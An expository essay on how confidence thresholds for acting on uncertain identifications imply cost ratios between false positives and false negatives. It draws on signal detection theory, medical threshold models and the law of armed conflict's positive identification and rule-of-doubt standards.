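# Decision thresholds for acting on uncertain perception, and the values they imply

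## Acting on an identification that may be wrong

An identification is an agent's best estimate of what is in front of it, such as a tank, a wanted person or a child at the kerb. The agent may be a soldier, a police officer, a driverless car or a weapon that selects its own targets. Because the estimate can be wrong, the agent needs a decision threshold, which is the level of confidence at or above which it acts. In software, the threshold is usually a number, such as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Armed forces tend to use the phrase "positive identification", which means reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target.

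Whoever sets a threshold decides, knowingly or not, how many wrongful actions to accept in order to miss fewer warranted ones. There are three questions to answer: what values a given threshold implies, who chooses it and on what grounds, and how far knowing it lets anyone predict what the agent will do. Most of the material comes from military targeting, but police face matching, DNA identification and automated driving illustrate some points more clearly.

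### From a sensor reading to an action

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) divides the work of an autonomous weapon into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The weapon is schematic, but the stages fit most agents that act on what they perceive.

Suppose sensors on an aircraft observe a vehicle on a road. They register some of its physical properties, such as its heat, outline and movement. A recognition program compares these readings with stored descriptions of known vehicles and gives each comparison a number, called a score.

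In *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, a US Air Force thesis, Kerns (2007) warns against reading recognition scores as probabilities. A score of 0.9 for "T-72" does not mean a 90 per cent chance that the vehicle is a T-72. He based this on a file of 3,893 test runs, each comparing one object with a library of five entries: four targets, which he named Tiger, Panzer, T-72 and Bradley, and a "clutter" entry meant to catch trees, bushes and animals. Each comparison produced a score between 0 and 1, but the five scores for an object did not add up to one, and an object could score high against all five entries. A Tiger often scored higher as clutter than as a Tiger.

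*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls a detector calibrated when its scores match how often it is correct, so that, for example, detections scored 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time. Many image-recognition networks are not calibrated, even though their outputs have the form of probabilities. In an example from *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), a network that judges whether an image contains a vehicle was overconfident in both directions, with raw scores too close to 0 and 1. The correction moved them towards the middle.

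Correcting the scores requires a record of cases where the truth is known. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes one way to do this, which is to group those cases by confidence, measure how often the program was right in each group, and fit a curve from confidence to accuracy. The value on the curve then replaces the raw score. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that calibration after training brought detectors' confidence significantly closer to their real chance of being correct.

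Suppose the vehicle on the road scores 0.92 as a T-72. In the test records, 70 of every 100 objects with about that score were T-72s, so its calibrated score is 0.70. Given the same evidence, an agent with a calibrated-score threshold of 0.6 attacks the vehicle, while an agent with a threshold of 0.9 holds fire.

The recognition program does not supply this last number, the threshold. Researchers compare detectors across a range of thresholds, but, as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out, anyone who uses a detector must settle on one. According to *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), evaluations often use a conventional threshold of 0.3 or 0.5, although choosing a good one is not trivial. Kerns's sponsor gave him the scores and five algorithms for turning them into verdicts, but no thresholds, so he built a spreadsheet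 in which users entered their own. One algorithm names the highest-scoring target if the score reaches the minimum for that target, and otherwise returns "Unknown". Another has no minimum and always names the highest-scoring library entry.

### How common the targets are

The figure of 70 in 100 depends on where the tests took place. Suppose that one object in ten in the test area was a T-72. This share of true targets among all the things the agent observes is the base rate. Before the score came in, the odds that the vehicle was a T-72 were 1 to 9; afterwards they were 7 to 3. The score multiplied the odds by 21, and 21 is its likelihood ratio: such a score is 21 times more probable if the object is a T-72 than if it is something else. The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

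odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence.

If the same program is used on other roads and its likelihood ratio stays at 21, the probability implied by a score of 0.92 depends on how common T-72s are. Where half of all vehicles are T-72s, the odds are 21 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent. Where one vehicle in a hundred is a T-72, the odds are 21 to 99, a probability of 17.5 per cent. An agent that needs 90 per cent certainty should therefore attack on the first road and hold fire on the second, though the score is the same. If it still treats 0.92 as a 70 per cent chance, it will underestimate the probability on the first road and overestimate it on the second.

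Kerns ties this to a difference between the people who build recognition systems and those who fly with them. A programmer wants to know how often the system correctly identifies a T-72. The pilot has only the system's verdict, and wants to know how often a vehicle labeled "T-72" is one. If T-72s are rare enough, the programmer's figure can be excellent while the pilot's is poor. The base rate changes from place to place, and calibration can too. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* warns that calibration often fails when a detector meets conditions unlike those of its training, and that the detector can then be overconfident or underconfident.

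### The four outcomes

An agent can act or hold back, and the object can be a target or something else. That makes four possible outcomes.

| | The agent acts | The agent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **The object is a target** | Correct action | False negative |
| **The object is something else** | False positive | Correct restraint |

A false positive is an action against something the agent has misidentified, such as attacking a civilian mistaken for a fighter. A false negative is a failure to act on something the agent was looking for. "Unknown" verdicts belong in the right-hand column because the agent does nothing. Kerns counted an "Unknown" as an error when the object was a real target.

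The legal principle of distinction requires everyone who takes part in an armed conflict to tell fighters from civilians and to attack only fighters and military objects. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the principle as the cornerstone of international humanitarian law.

In the wide sense, a military objective is a person or object that the law of war allows a force to attack. An object qualifies only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage. Baripedia's *The substantive rules of the law of armed conflict* notes that Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty rule on distinction, first uses the term for objects alone, then uses it at the end of the sentence to cover combatants as well.

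Both errors occur at any realistic threshold. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) uses a hypothetical autonomous weapon that recognises armoured vehicles with 85 per cent precision (the share of its "target" verdicts that are right) and 75 per cent recall (the share of real targets it finds). For every 100 armoured vehicles present, the weapon would find 75, miss 25, and wrongly label about 13 other objects as armoured vehicles. A different threshold would change these figures.

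People make the same errors without any software. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) reports on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In some, commanders had deliberately judged the military gain to be worth the harm to civilians. The vast majority came from human error. Decision-makers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants and attacked them. Attacks on civilians mistaken for combatants are false positives in the sense of the table. Missing signs of civilians can be a different kind of error, because the attacker may identify the target correctly but not notice the people beside it. A stricter threshold for identifying the target would not prevent that.

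### Why lowering one error raises the other

Douer and Meyer use signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of telling signals from noise, to describe the agent's difficulty. Each object produces a reading on a single scale. Targets tend to produce higher readings than other objects, but the ranges overlap. In the simplest version, the two sets of readings follow bell curves of the same width, and the sensor's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The picture below shows a sensor with a d′ of 2, with other objects centred on −1 and targets on +1. Each mark stands for 2% of the objects of its kind.

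```
Reading      Other objects          Targets
below -2     ########
-2 to -1     #################      #
-1 to  0     #################      #######
 0 to  1     #######                #################
 1 to  2     #                      #################
above  2                            ########
```

The agent has to draw a line on this scale and act on every higher reading. As long as the base rate stays the same, a higher reading means a higher probability that the object is a target, so requiring more confidence means moving the line to a higher reading, which is further down the picture. Marks below the line for non-targets are false positives, and marks above it for targets are false negatives.

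| Agent acts on readings above | Likelihood ratio at the line | False positives per 100 other objects | False negatives per 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14 | 50 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 2 | 50 |

Moving the line from 0 to 1 spares 14 more of every 100 other objects but misses 34 more of every 100 targets. Moving it from 0 to −1 misses 14 fewer targets but spares 34 fewer other objects. With this sensor, moving the line cannot reduce both kinds of error at once.

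A better sensor can reduce both errors at once. If d′ rises from 2 to 3, the curves move apart and overlap less. With the line midway between the peaks, both errors fall from 16 to about 7 in 100. The sensor's owner could instead hold false positives at 2 in 100 and cut missed targets from 50 to 16 in 100. Someone still has to decide how to divide the improvement between the two kinds of error.

A second, independent source of information has a similar effect. In Douer and Meyer's model, a human operator and an automated module each observe a different property of the object. If both have a d′ of 2 and their errors are unrelated, the pair can reach a d′ of at most √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, which would reduce both error rates to about 8 in 100 with the cutoff at the midpoint. They will usually do somewhat worse, because the module reports only its classification, "target" or "noise", not the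 reading behind it. The operator's best policy is then to use two cutoffs, a lower one for objects the module classifies as targets and a higher one for the rest.

Choosing a threshold helps little when the sensor cannot detect the feature that matters. Devitt and colleagues give the example of the red cross or red crescent on a medical building, whose colour may not show up through a pilot's infrared sensor. A marked hospital and an unmarked building of the same shape can then look alike. A threshold high enough to protect the hospital would also rule out attacking the other building, even if it were a military objective.

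Calibration does not remove the trade-off either. According to *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, better-calibrated scores are useful but do not by themselves guarantee any particular rate of missed fires. For example, in an area where one object in ten is a target, a program that gave every object a score of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would miss every target.

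In Douer and Meyer's model, the best threshold depends on the base rate and on four values, one for each outcome, so the two curves alone don't determine which row of the table to prefer. The sensor can't supply these values. They may come from the system's designers, its operators or the organisation that deploys it, and the model allows for designers and operators who disagree. Douer and Meyer give the example of a very high penalty for classifying a civilian as a legitimate target.

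## How a threshold implies a cost for each error

Once someone supplies values for the outcomes, simple arithmetic gives the best threshold. Anyone can also work backward from a threshold to calculate how much worse a false positive would have to be than a false negative for that threshold to be the best one.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure a scientist should be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. It should take more evidence to declare a drug free of lethal levels of a toxic ingredient than to declare a batch of belt buckles sound. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) point out in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* that the philosophers who followed Rudner rarely said how much more, and turn to signal detection theory for a numerical answer.

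### The rule and its inverse

Let p be the calibrated probability that the vehicle on the road is a T-72. Suppose the loss is 9 units for attacking something else, 1 unit for missing a T-72, and 0 for either correct outcome. If the agent attacks, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss (the average over many vehicles with the same p) is 9 × (1 − p). If it holds fire, its expected loss is p.

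At p = 0.8, the average loss is 1.8 for attacking and 0.8 for holding fire, so the agent should hold fire even though the vehicle is probably a T-72. At p = 0.95, the average loss is 0.45 for attacking and 0.95 for holding fire, so it should attack. The two losses are equal at p = 0.9.

For other losses, let R be the loss from a false positive divided by the loss from a false negative. Acting is better when R × (1 − p) is smaller than p, which rearranges to

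act when p > R / (1 + R).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. Solving for R gives

R = t / (1 − t).

This R is the implied cost ratio, the ratio of losses that would make t the best threshold.

| Threshold | Implied cost ratio | Chance of error at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

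Of every ten objects with a 0.9 probability of being targets, nine are targets. An agent that raises its threshold just above 0.9 misses those nine to avoid one false positive, which is worthwhile only if a false positive is at least nine times as bad as a miss.

When the threshold is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the ratio. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the ratio by 9, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by about 10. Below 0.5, the ratio is less than one, and the agent can act on identifications that are more likely wrong than right. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

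Kaivanto and Steel treat the values a threshold implies as a reconstruction, meaning they would justify the threshold if someone held them, but whoever set it may have had other reasons or simply followed a convention.

### Counting all four outcomes

Correct outcomes usually have costs and benefits too. With a value for each of the four outcomes, the same comparison of expected values gives

R = (value of correct restraint − value of a false positive) / (value of a correct action − value of a false negative).

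R is the agent's loss from acting on something that is not a target, divided by its loss from failing to act on a real one. The threshold probability for acting is R / (1 + R).

Kaivanto and Steel give a medical example that uses costs DeBaun and Sox estimated in 1991 for lead-poisoning tests in the United States. The estimates include medical bills and the wider economic cost of the illness.

| | Test positive | Test negative |
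|---|---|---|
| **Lead poisoning** | $4,361 | $6,159 |
| **No lead poisoning** | $168 | $63 |

Lead poisoning is expensive even when doctors find it, so missing a case adds only $1,798 to its cost. A false alarm adds $105. R is therefore 105/1,798, or about 0.058, and the threshold is about 5.5 per cent. Using the total costs of the two errors instead, $168 for a false alarm and $6,159 for a missed case, would give a threshold of 2.7 per cent, about half the correct figure.

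All four values need the same starting point, and Elkan recommends using the agent's position before it decides. He found mixed starting points in a published table of bank-loan costs. The table lists a cost of 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. This inconsistency distorts the bank's totals but doesn't change the threshold, because the difference between lending and refusing is still 1 for a customer who would repay and 5 for one who would default.

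Other accounting mistakes do move the threshold. Suppose destroying a tank is worth 1 unit. An analyst who enters +1 for destroying it and −1 for leaving it intact has counted the same tank twice. If a false positive costs 9 units, this lowers the implied ratio of false-positive cost to false-negative cost from 9 to 4.5, and the threshold from 0.9 to about 0.82.

Elkan also shows that multiplying all four values by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which action is best. A threshold of 0.9 therefore fits an agent whose losses from the two errors are 9 and 1, and also one whose losses are 9 million and 1 million. The threshold determines the ratio of the two losses but not their size.

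The formula also holds only if each error is worse than the matching correct outcome. If attacking a non-target were no worse than leaving it alone, the best policy would be to attack everything, whatever the probability.

### Radar, medicine and software

Specialists in several fields have derived versions of this rule. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, considered an observer who receives a varying voltage, as from a radar set, and must decide whether it contains a signal or only noise. The best receiver, they showed, calculates the likelihood ratio and reports a signal when the ratio exceeds an "operating level". They left the level to the observer, whose choice would depend on such things as the permissible rate of false alarms, the prior probabilities and the relative importance of the errors. In this form the rule is

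act when the likelihood ratio > R × odds against a target before the evidence.

If one object in twenty is a target, the odds against are 19 to 1, so an agent with an R of 9 needs a likelihood ratio above 171. David Green and John Swets applied the theory to human perception in a 1966 textbook that became a standard reference.

In medicine, the rule goes back to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who in 1975 asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the answer as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This is the rule above, with R written as H/B.

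A drug might seriously harm 2 in 100 of the people who take it and prevent serious illness in 10 of every 100 who have the disease. Treating 100 people with the disease would bring a net benefit of 8, and treating 100 without it would bring a net harm of 2. The ratio of harm to benefit, R, is then 0.25, and the threshold for treatment is a 20 per cent probability of disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for the patient's own preferences. With the same drug and the same evidence, a patient who regards the drug's harms as twice as bad as the illness it prevents has a threshold of 40 per cent.

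The threshold also depends on how well the action works, which *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) includes in its model. If the drug prevented illness in only 5 of every 100 patients with the disease, the first patient's threshold would rise to 40 per cent too. The threshold for firing a missile is likewise higher if the missile often misses, provided the harm from firing at the wrong object stays the same.

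Elkan derived the rule for software that sorts things into classes. He notes that standard learning programs are built to maximize the number of correct verdicts, so they implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. That threshold implies that the two errors are equally bad, even if nobody decided that they were. He recommends having the program estimate probabilities and then applying the threshold that the costs require. scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, now includes a tool that tunes the threshold to a table of costs and gains, and its documentation cites his paper.

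### A worked example with 1,000 objects

The earlier sensor, with a d′ of 2, has readings that centre on −1 for other objects and +1 for targets. If it observes 1,000 objects, of which 50 are targets, the odds against any given object being a target are 19 to 1 before its reading is considered.

For this sensor, the likelihood ratio at a reading x is e^(2x). A probability threshold of 0.9 requires odds of 9 to 1 after the evidence, and so a likelihood ratio of 9 × 19 = 171, which the sensor reaches at a reading of 2.57. About 5.8 per cent of targets and about 0.018 per cent of other objects give higher readings. A threshold of 0.5 requires a likelihood ratio of 19, which the sensor reaches at 1.47.

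The table gives the average results. Its last two columns show the total loss, first with the two errors counted as equally bad and then with a false positive counted as nine times as bad as a miss.

| Threshold | Correct actions | False positives | Missed targets | Total loss, R = 1 | Total loss, R = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.9 | 6.4 | 34.1 | 40.5 | 91.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.17 | 47.1 | 47.3 | 48.6 |
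| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.001 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each threshold gives the smallest loss under its own ratio: 0.5 if the errors are equally bad, and 0.9 if a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative. In the second case, an agent that used 0.5 would do more harm than one that never acted. Even 0.9 gives a loss of 48.6, only slightly less than the 50 from never acting, because this sensor rarely gives a reading strong enough to justify an attack.

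The implied ratio is easily confused with the ratio of missed targets to false positives. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent misses nearly 280 targets for every false positive, but the implied ratio is still 9 to 1 because it describes only the objects right at the threshold. Most of the missed targets gave readings much like those of other objects, so the agent could not have attacked them without also attacking many non-targets.

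Most of the objects the agent attacks at the 0.9 threshold have probabilities above 0.9, so about 5 or 6 per cent of its attacks are mistakes, not 10 per cent. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 spares 6.2 other objects and gives up 13 targets, an average of about two targets for each object spared. The ratio rises from one target per object at 0.5 to nine at 0.9.

### Looking again or asking a person

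Many agents can take another look or refer the case to a person instead of deciding immediately whether to act. The engineer C. K. Chow extended the same comparison of losses to a third option with his reject rule, which specifies when a recognition program should decline to give a verdict.

If the losses stay at 9 for a false positive and 1 for a false negative, but the agent can also run a check that adds a loss of 0.3 and always gives the correct answer, the agent has three options. It can act, not act, or check, and it picks the one with the smallest expected loss.

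| Probability of a target | Act | Ignore | Refer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Ignore |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Refer |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Refer |
| 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.3 | Act |

Acting is better than referring when 9 × (1 − p) is below 0.3, which means p is above 0.967. Ignoring is better than referring when p is below 0.3. The agent should refer when p is between those two values. Referring is most useful at p = 0.9, where acting and ignoring each cost 0.9 on average, so it would never be worthwhile if it cost more than 0.9.

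This agent would refer about 42 of the 1,000 objects, and 23 of those would be targets. It would attack fewer than one object on its own. Missed targets would fall from 47 to 26, and the total loss, including the checks, would fall from 48.6 to about 38.9.

Tests can be wrong, and some are dangerous. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, allowed for this by calculating two thresholds for the probability of disease from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only between them. The range between the thresholds is narrower when the test is less reliable or riskier.

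Some systems refer cases to a human even though no one has specified how bad each error would be. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2014) trained an agent in a driving simulator to request a demonstration from its human teacher whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. The program calculated the threshold from earlier examples, to catch situations in which examples of different actions overlapped. The calculation included no value for the teacher's time or for a wrong manoeuvre, so the formula cannot recover one from the threshold.

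They also point out that an agent with only a confidence threshold can fail to ask for help when it should. If a program's examples form a ring, it may be most confident in the middle, where it has no examples. Their agent therefore also asked for help when the nearest earlier example was more than three times as far away as the average distance between neighbouring examples. It paused while it waited, which a car in traffic or a ship under missile attack may be unable to do. In such cases the cost of a check includes whatever happens during the delay.

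### Capping false positives instead

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson devised a way to set a threshold without stating any losses. The user fixes the highest acceptable false positive rate (the share of non-targets on which the agent acts), then chooses the rule that finds the most targets within that limit. The best rule is again to act when the likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold. Peterson and colleagues list the "Neyman-Pearson observer" among the methods their receiver supports, so the methods differ only in how the user picks the operating level.

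The cap is appealing in practice because nobody has to compare a wrongful attack with a missed target, or know how common targets are. But it still implies a comparison of those losses, which can be very different from what people would expect from the cap.

Suppose a commander caps the false positive rate at 5 per cent and uses the same sensor on the same 1,000 objects. The agent finds about 32 of the 50 targets. It also attacks 47 or 48 of the 950 other objects, so about 60 per cent of its attacks are mistakes. Kaivanto and Steel calculate that with a d′ of 2, a 5 per cent cap corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3.63. Dividing this by the odds of 19 to 1 against a target gives an R of 0.19. The cap is therefore the best choice only if missing a target is about five times as bad as attacking something else. To match a ratio of 9 to 1, the commander would have to lower the cap to about 0.018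 per cent.

A worse sensor makes the implied ratio even more lopsided. With a d′ of 0.2, a 5 per cent cap corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.36 and an R of about 0.07, so a miss would have to be about 14 times as bad as a false positive. The ratio also changes with the base rate. Many scientific fields use 5 per cent as a standard cap when they test hypotheses, and Kaivanto and Steel make the same objection to that practice, that a fixed cap suits only certain combinations of base rate and losses.

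### When the ratio can be read off a threshold

The formula t / (1 − t) gives the right ratio only if the agent's scores are calibrated, the set of options is known, and the losses are additive.

Calibration can change the implied cost ratio severalfold. In the earlier example, only 70 of every 100 objects that scored about 0.92 were T-72s. A threshold of 0.92 on the raw score seems to imply a ratio of 11.5 to 1, but the agent is acting on a 70 per cent chance, which implies a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Elkan notes that the naive Bayesian classifier, a common type of program, tends to rank cases in the right order but usually gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He advises testing to find which score corresponds to the probability that the costs require.

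The same problem affects Kerns's spreadsheet, where users entered thresholds for scores that were not probabilities. Kerns considered basing the thresholds on the costs of misidentification, but thought these could be "purely subjective" and left them as a possible addition for later versions. Without test records to convert the scores to probabilities, nobody could work out a cost ratio from users' thresholds.

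The threshold also depends on the available options, because an agent that can check at a small loss will demand more certainty before it acts. If the losses are 9 for a wrongful attack, 1 for wrongly holding back and 0.3 for checking, the agent attacks only above a probability of 0.967. An outsider who did not know about the check would calculate a loss ratio of 29 to 1. If the loss for checking were 0.1, the threshold would be 0.989 and the apparent ratio 89 to 1, even though the loss for a wrongful attack would still be 9.

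Losses are additive if the total is the number of false positives times a fixed loss for each, plus the number of false negatives times a fixed loss for each. Douer and Meyer count wasted ammunition among the losses from attacking the wrong object. That loss isn't fixed when ammunition is scarce, because wasting the last missile is worse than wasting one of many. Additivity also fails if a tenth wrongful attack does more damage than the first, for instance because it turns a population against the force.

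The losses also must not already include the probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues give the case of a patient who has had a blood clot and may have another. If the doctor defines the disease as a second clot and also counts that clot as the harm that treatment prevents, the doctor counts the same risk twice. To avoid this, they take the diagnosis as certain and set the threshold on the risk of another clot. A drug that harms 2 in 100 patients and prevents 80 per cent of further clots is then worth giving when that risk exceeds 0.02/0.8, or 2.5 per cent.

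Stakes often differ from one object to the next, and the right threshold differs with them. In Elkan's credit card example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a payment, it earns 2 per cent of the amount when the payment is legitimate and loses the full amount when it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 40 per cent, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4 per cent.

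When one threshold covers objects with different stakes, R is an average. Suppose that 99 of every 100 non-targets at the threshold are decoys and one is a bus full of civilians. If missing a target and attacking a decoy each cost 1 unit, and attacking the bus costs 801, the average false positive costs 9 and the best threshold is 0.9. An agent that assigned a cost of 9 to attacking either a decoy or a bus would have the same best threshold.

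## What "positive identification" and similar standards require

Armed forces usually state a threshold in words. They tell soldiers to be reasonably certain of a target, or to hold fire if they have substantial doubt. Like a number, such a phrase implies a ratio between the harm of wrongly firing and the harm of wrongly holding fire, but nobody can work out that ratio without first deciding what probability the phrase stands for.

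### From the Gulf War to Afghanistan and Iraq

In the Gulf War of 1990–91, US pilots could not release a weapon unless they had positively identified the target, according to the Defense Department's report to Congress on the war, quoted in Schmitt and Schauss's *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019). The US military later adopted the requirement for ground combat, at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, as a practical way of applying the principle of distinction (John Merriam, *Affirmative Target Identification*, 2016, cited in Schmitt and Schauss).

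Cards issued to US land forces defined positive identification as "reasonable certainty" of a legitimate military target. The cards summarised the forces' rules of engagement, which are the directives that tell troops when, where, how and against whom they may use force. The term is now widespread among US allies. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, reports that the French military manual also defines it as reasonable certainty that an individual or object is a valid military objective. The manual also requires the target to be "functionally and geospatially defined", meaning that the attacker knows what it does and where it is. French forces have to establish this twice, when they analyse the target and again before they attack.

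### What the attacker has to be certain of

"Legitimate military target" is a legal category, so knowing what an object is may not be enough. Suppose a recognition program gives a calibrated probability of 95 per cent that a vehicle is a T-72, but one in ten of the T-72s on that road belongs to an ally. If nothing else on the road is a target, the probability that the vehicle is a lawful target is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 per cent. An agent with a threshold of 0.9 would attack if it applied the threshold to the vehicle's type, but would hold fire if it applied it to the vehicle's legal status.

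With people, the difference can be much larger. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of someone digging a hole beside a road. A good camera can show beyond doubt that he is digging but not whether he is planting a bomb. In their similar example of a house that fighters once used to store weapons, the attacker may be sure that it is the right house but not know whether the fighters still use it.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the law allows an attack on such a target, and confirming that the object they are about to hit is the one they assessed. The duty concerns the particular object, so even if everyone agrees that rocket launchers are military objectives, the attacker still has to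 find out whether the vehicle in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

An identification can also go out of date. The British manual requires commanders to keep reviewing their target lists, because a headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. Under the Norwegian manual, soldiers who lose sight of a person they mean to attack must identify that person again.

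Article 57 requires attackers to do what is feasible to identify their targets correctly. An early draft would have required them to ensure that the identification was correct, but Sari recounts that the states negotiating the treaty thought this unrealistic. An attacker can therefore kill civilians by mistake without breaking the rule.

### The rule of doubt

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets a default for cases that remain uncertain. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether such an object is being used to contribute to military action, "it shall be presumed not to be so used". More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but the United States has not.

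Neither article specifies how much doubt it takes. If any doubt were enough, the threshold would be a probability of 1 and the implied cost ratio would be infinite, so no number of missed targets could justify the risk of one mistaken attack. Schmitt and Schauss reject this reading because states have always attacked some targets despite doubt. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty comes closest to it, advising attackers with "only slight doubt" to call for more information. According to Sari, most specialists consider even that unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete.

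The states that negotiated the treaty between 1974 and 1977 could have chosen more precise wording. Australia proposed that a person should be presumed a civilian until his status was "otherwise established". Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed that the presumption should last until there were "reasonable grounds for supposing that he is about to commit a hostile act". The Australian wording gives no test for when a status is established, although it sounds strict. Under the Belgian and British wording, much weaker evidence would have been enough, but it had to concern what the person was about to do, so a fighter asleep in civilian clothes would have kept his protection.

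The conference rejected both amendments. Its only change to the rule was to replace "presumed" with "considered", to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about prisoners of war. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, argue in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts on Articles of War, that the change matters. In their view, a presumption stands until someone rebuts it, as in court, whereas "considered" only tells soldiers how to treat people they actually have doubts about. Bothe, Partsch and Solf, who took part in the conference and wrote a leading commentary on the treaty, thought the two words meant the same thing here. Under either reading, the treaty article doesn't specify how much doubt is needed for the rule to apply.

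The rule on objects began as a Swedish proposal. Some delegates wanted an exception for zones where opposing troops are in contact, because they thought soldiers there could not safely treat a building as civilian when in doubt. The conference's rapporteur warned against a rule that troops were unlikely to obey, and the US delegation made a similar objection. The conference nonetheless adopted the presumption without the exception. The presumption is narrow, however. Nasu and Watts note that it excludes installations such as transport and communications facilities, which are not normally dedicated to civilian purposes alone. It also covers only how an object is being used, not its location or any future military purpose.

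Bothe, Partsch and Solf did conclude from the negotiations that an attacker may at least not act on mere speculation. Schmitt and Schauss found no opposition to that limit, and even the US manual, which at the time denied that the rule of doubt bound everyone, included it. The limit rules out attacks based on almost no evidence, but it doesn't settle whether an attacker may strike a man who is probably, but not certainly, a fighter.

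### What national manuals say

States have set different standards of certainty. According to Sari's comparison, the test is "substantial doubt" in the United Kingdom and "more likely than not" in Norway, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty and the United States requires an honest, genuine belief.

The British manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. This rule does not override the commander's duty to protect his own troops or to "preserve the military situation". Schmitt and Schauss conclude that whether a doubt counts as substantial therefore depends partly on the military circumstances. Norway's manual allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. According to Nasu and Watts, it also calls for weighing the remaining doubt against the consequences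 of not attacking. A probability just over one half may therefore not always be enough.

Under Spain's manual, an attacker in doubt should seek further information, and may treat something as a military objective only after reaching reasonable certainty. Denmark's manual says the evidence should include several types of information, preferably independent of one another. Independent sources can reduce both kinds of error at once, as in Douer and Meyer's model.

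International groups of experts have not set a numerical threshold either. In a manual on air and missile warfare, the test is whether the doubt would cause a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances to hold back. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on cyber operations, calls the required level of doubt "unsettled".

The 2015 edition of the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, on the grounds that a presumption could demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The July 2023 edition, which Sari still cites in 2026, reverses this position. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) recounts that commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

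Sari's summary of the US standard as an honest and genuine belief matches the manual's 2023 text, but commanders must also use professional judgement, take feasible precautions to verify the target and try to reduce the risk to civilians. If they do, they may attack "even if they have some doubt". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. The manual expressly rejects any "fixed standard of evidence or proof".

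Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, reads these passages as requiring a belief to be both sincere and reasonable. A commander who sincerely believed, on little evidence, that every man in a village was a fighter would meet only the first requirement. But the manual puts both under the heading "Good Faith". Voss notes that the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn thinks the text could be read as setting a purely subjective standard, or as giving commanders so much discretion that the presumption means little.

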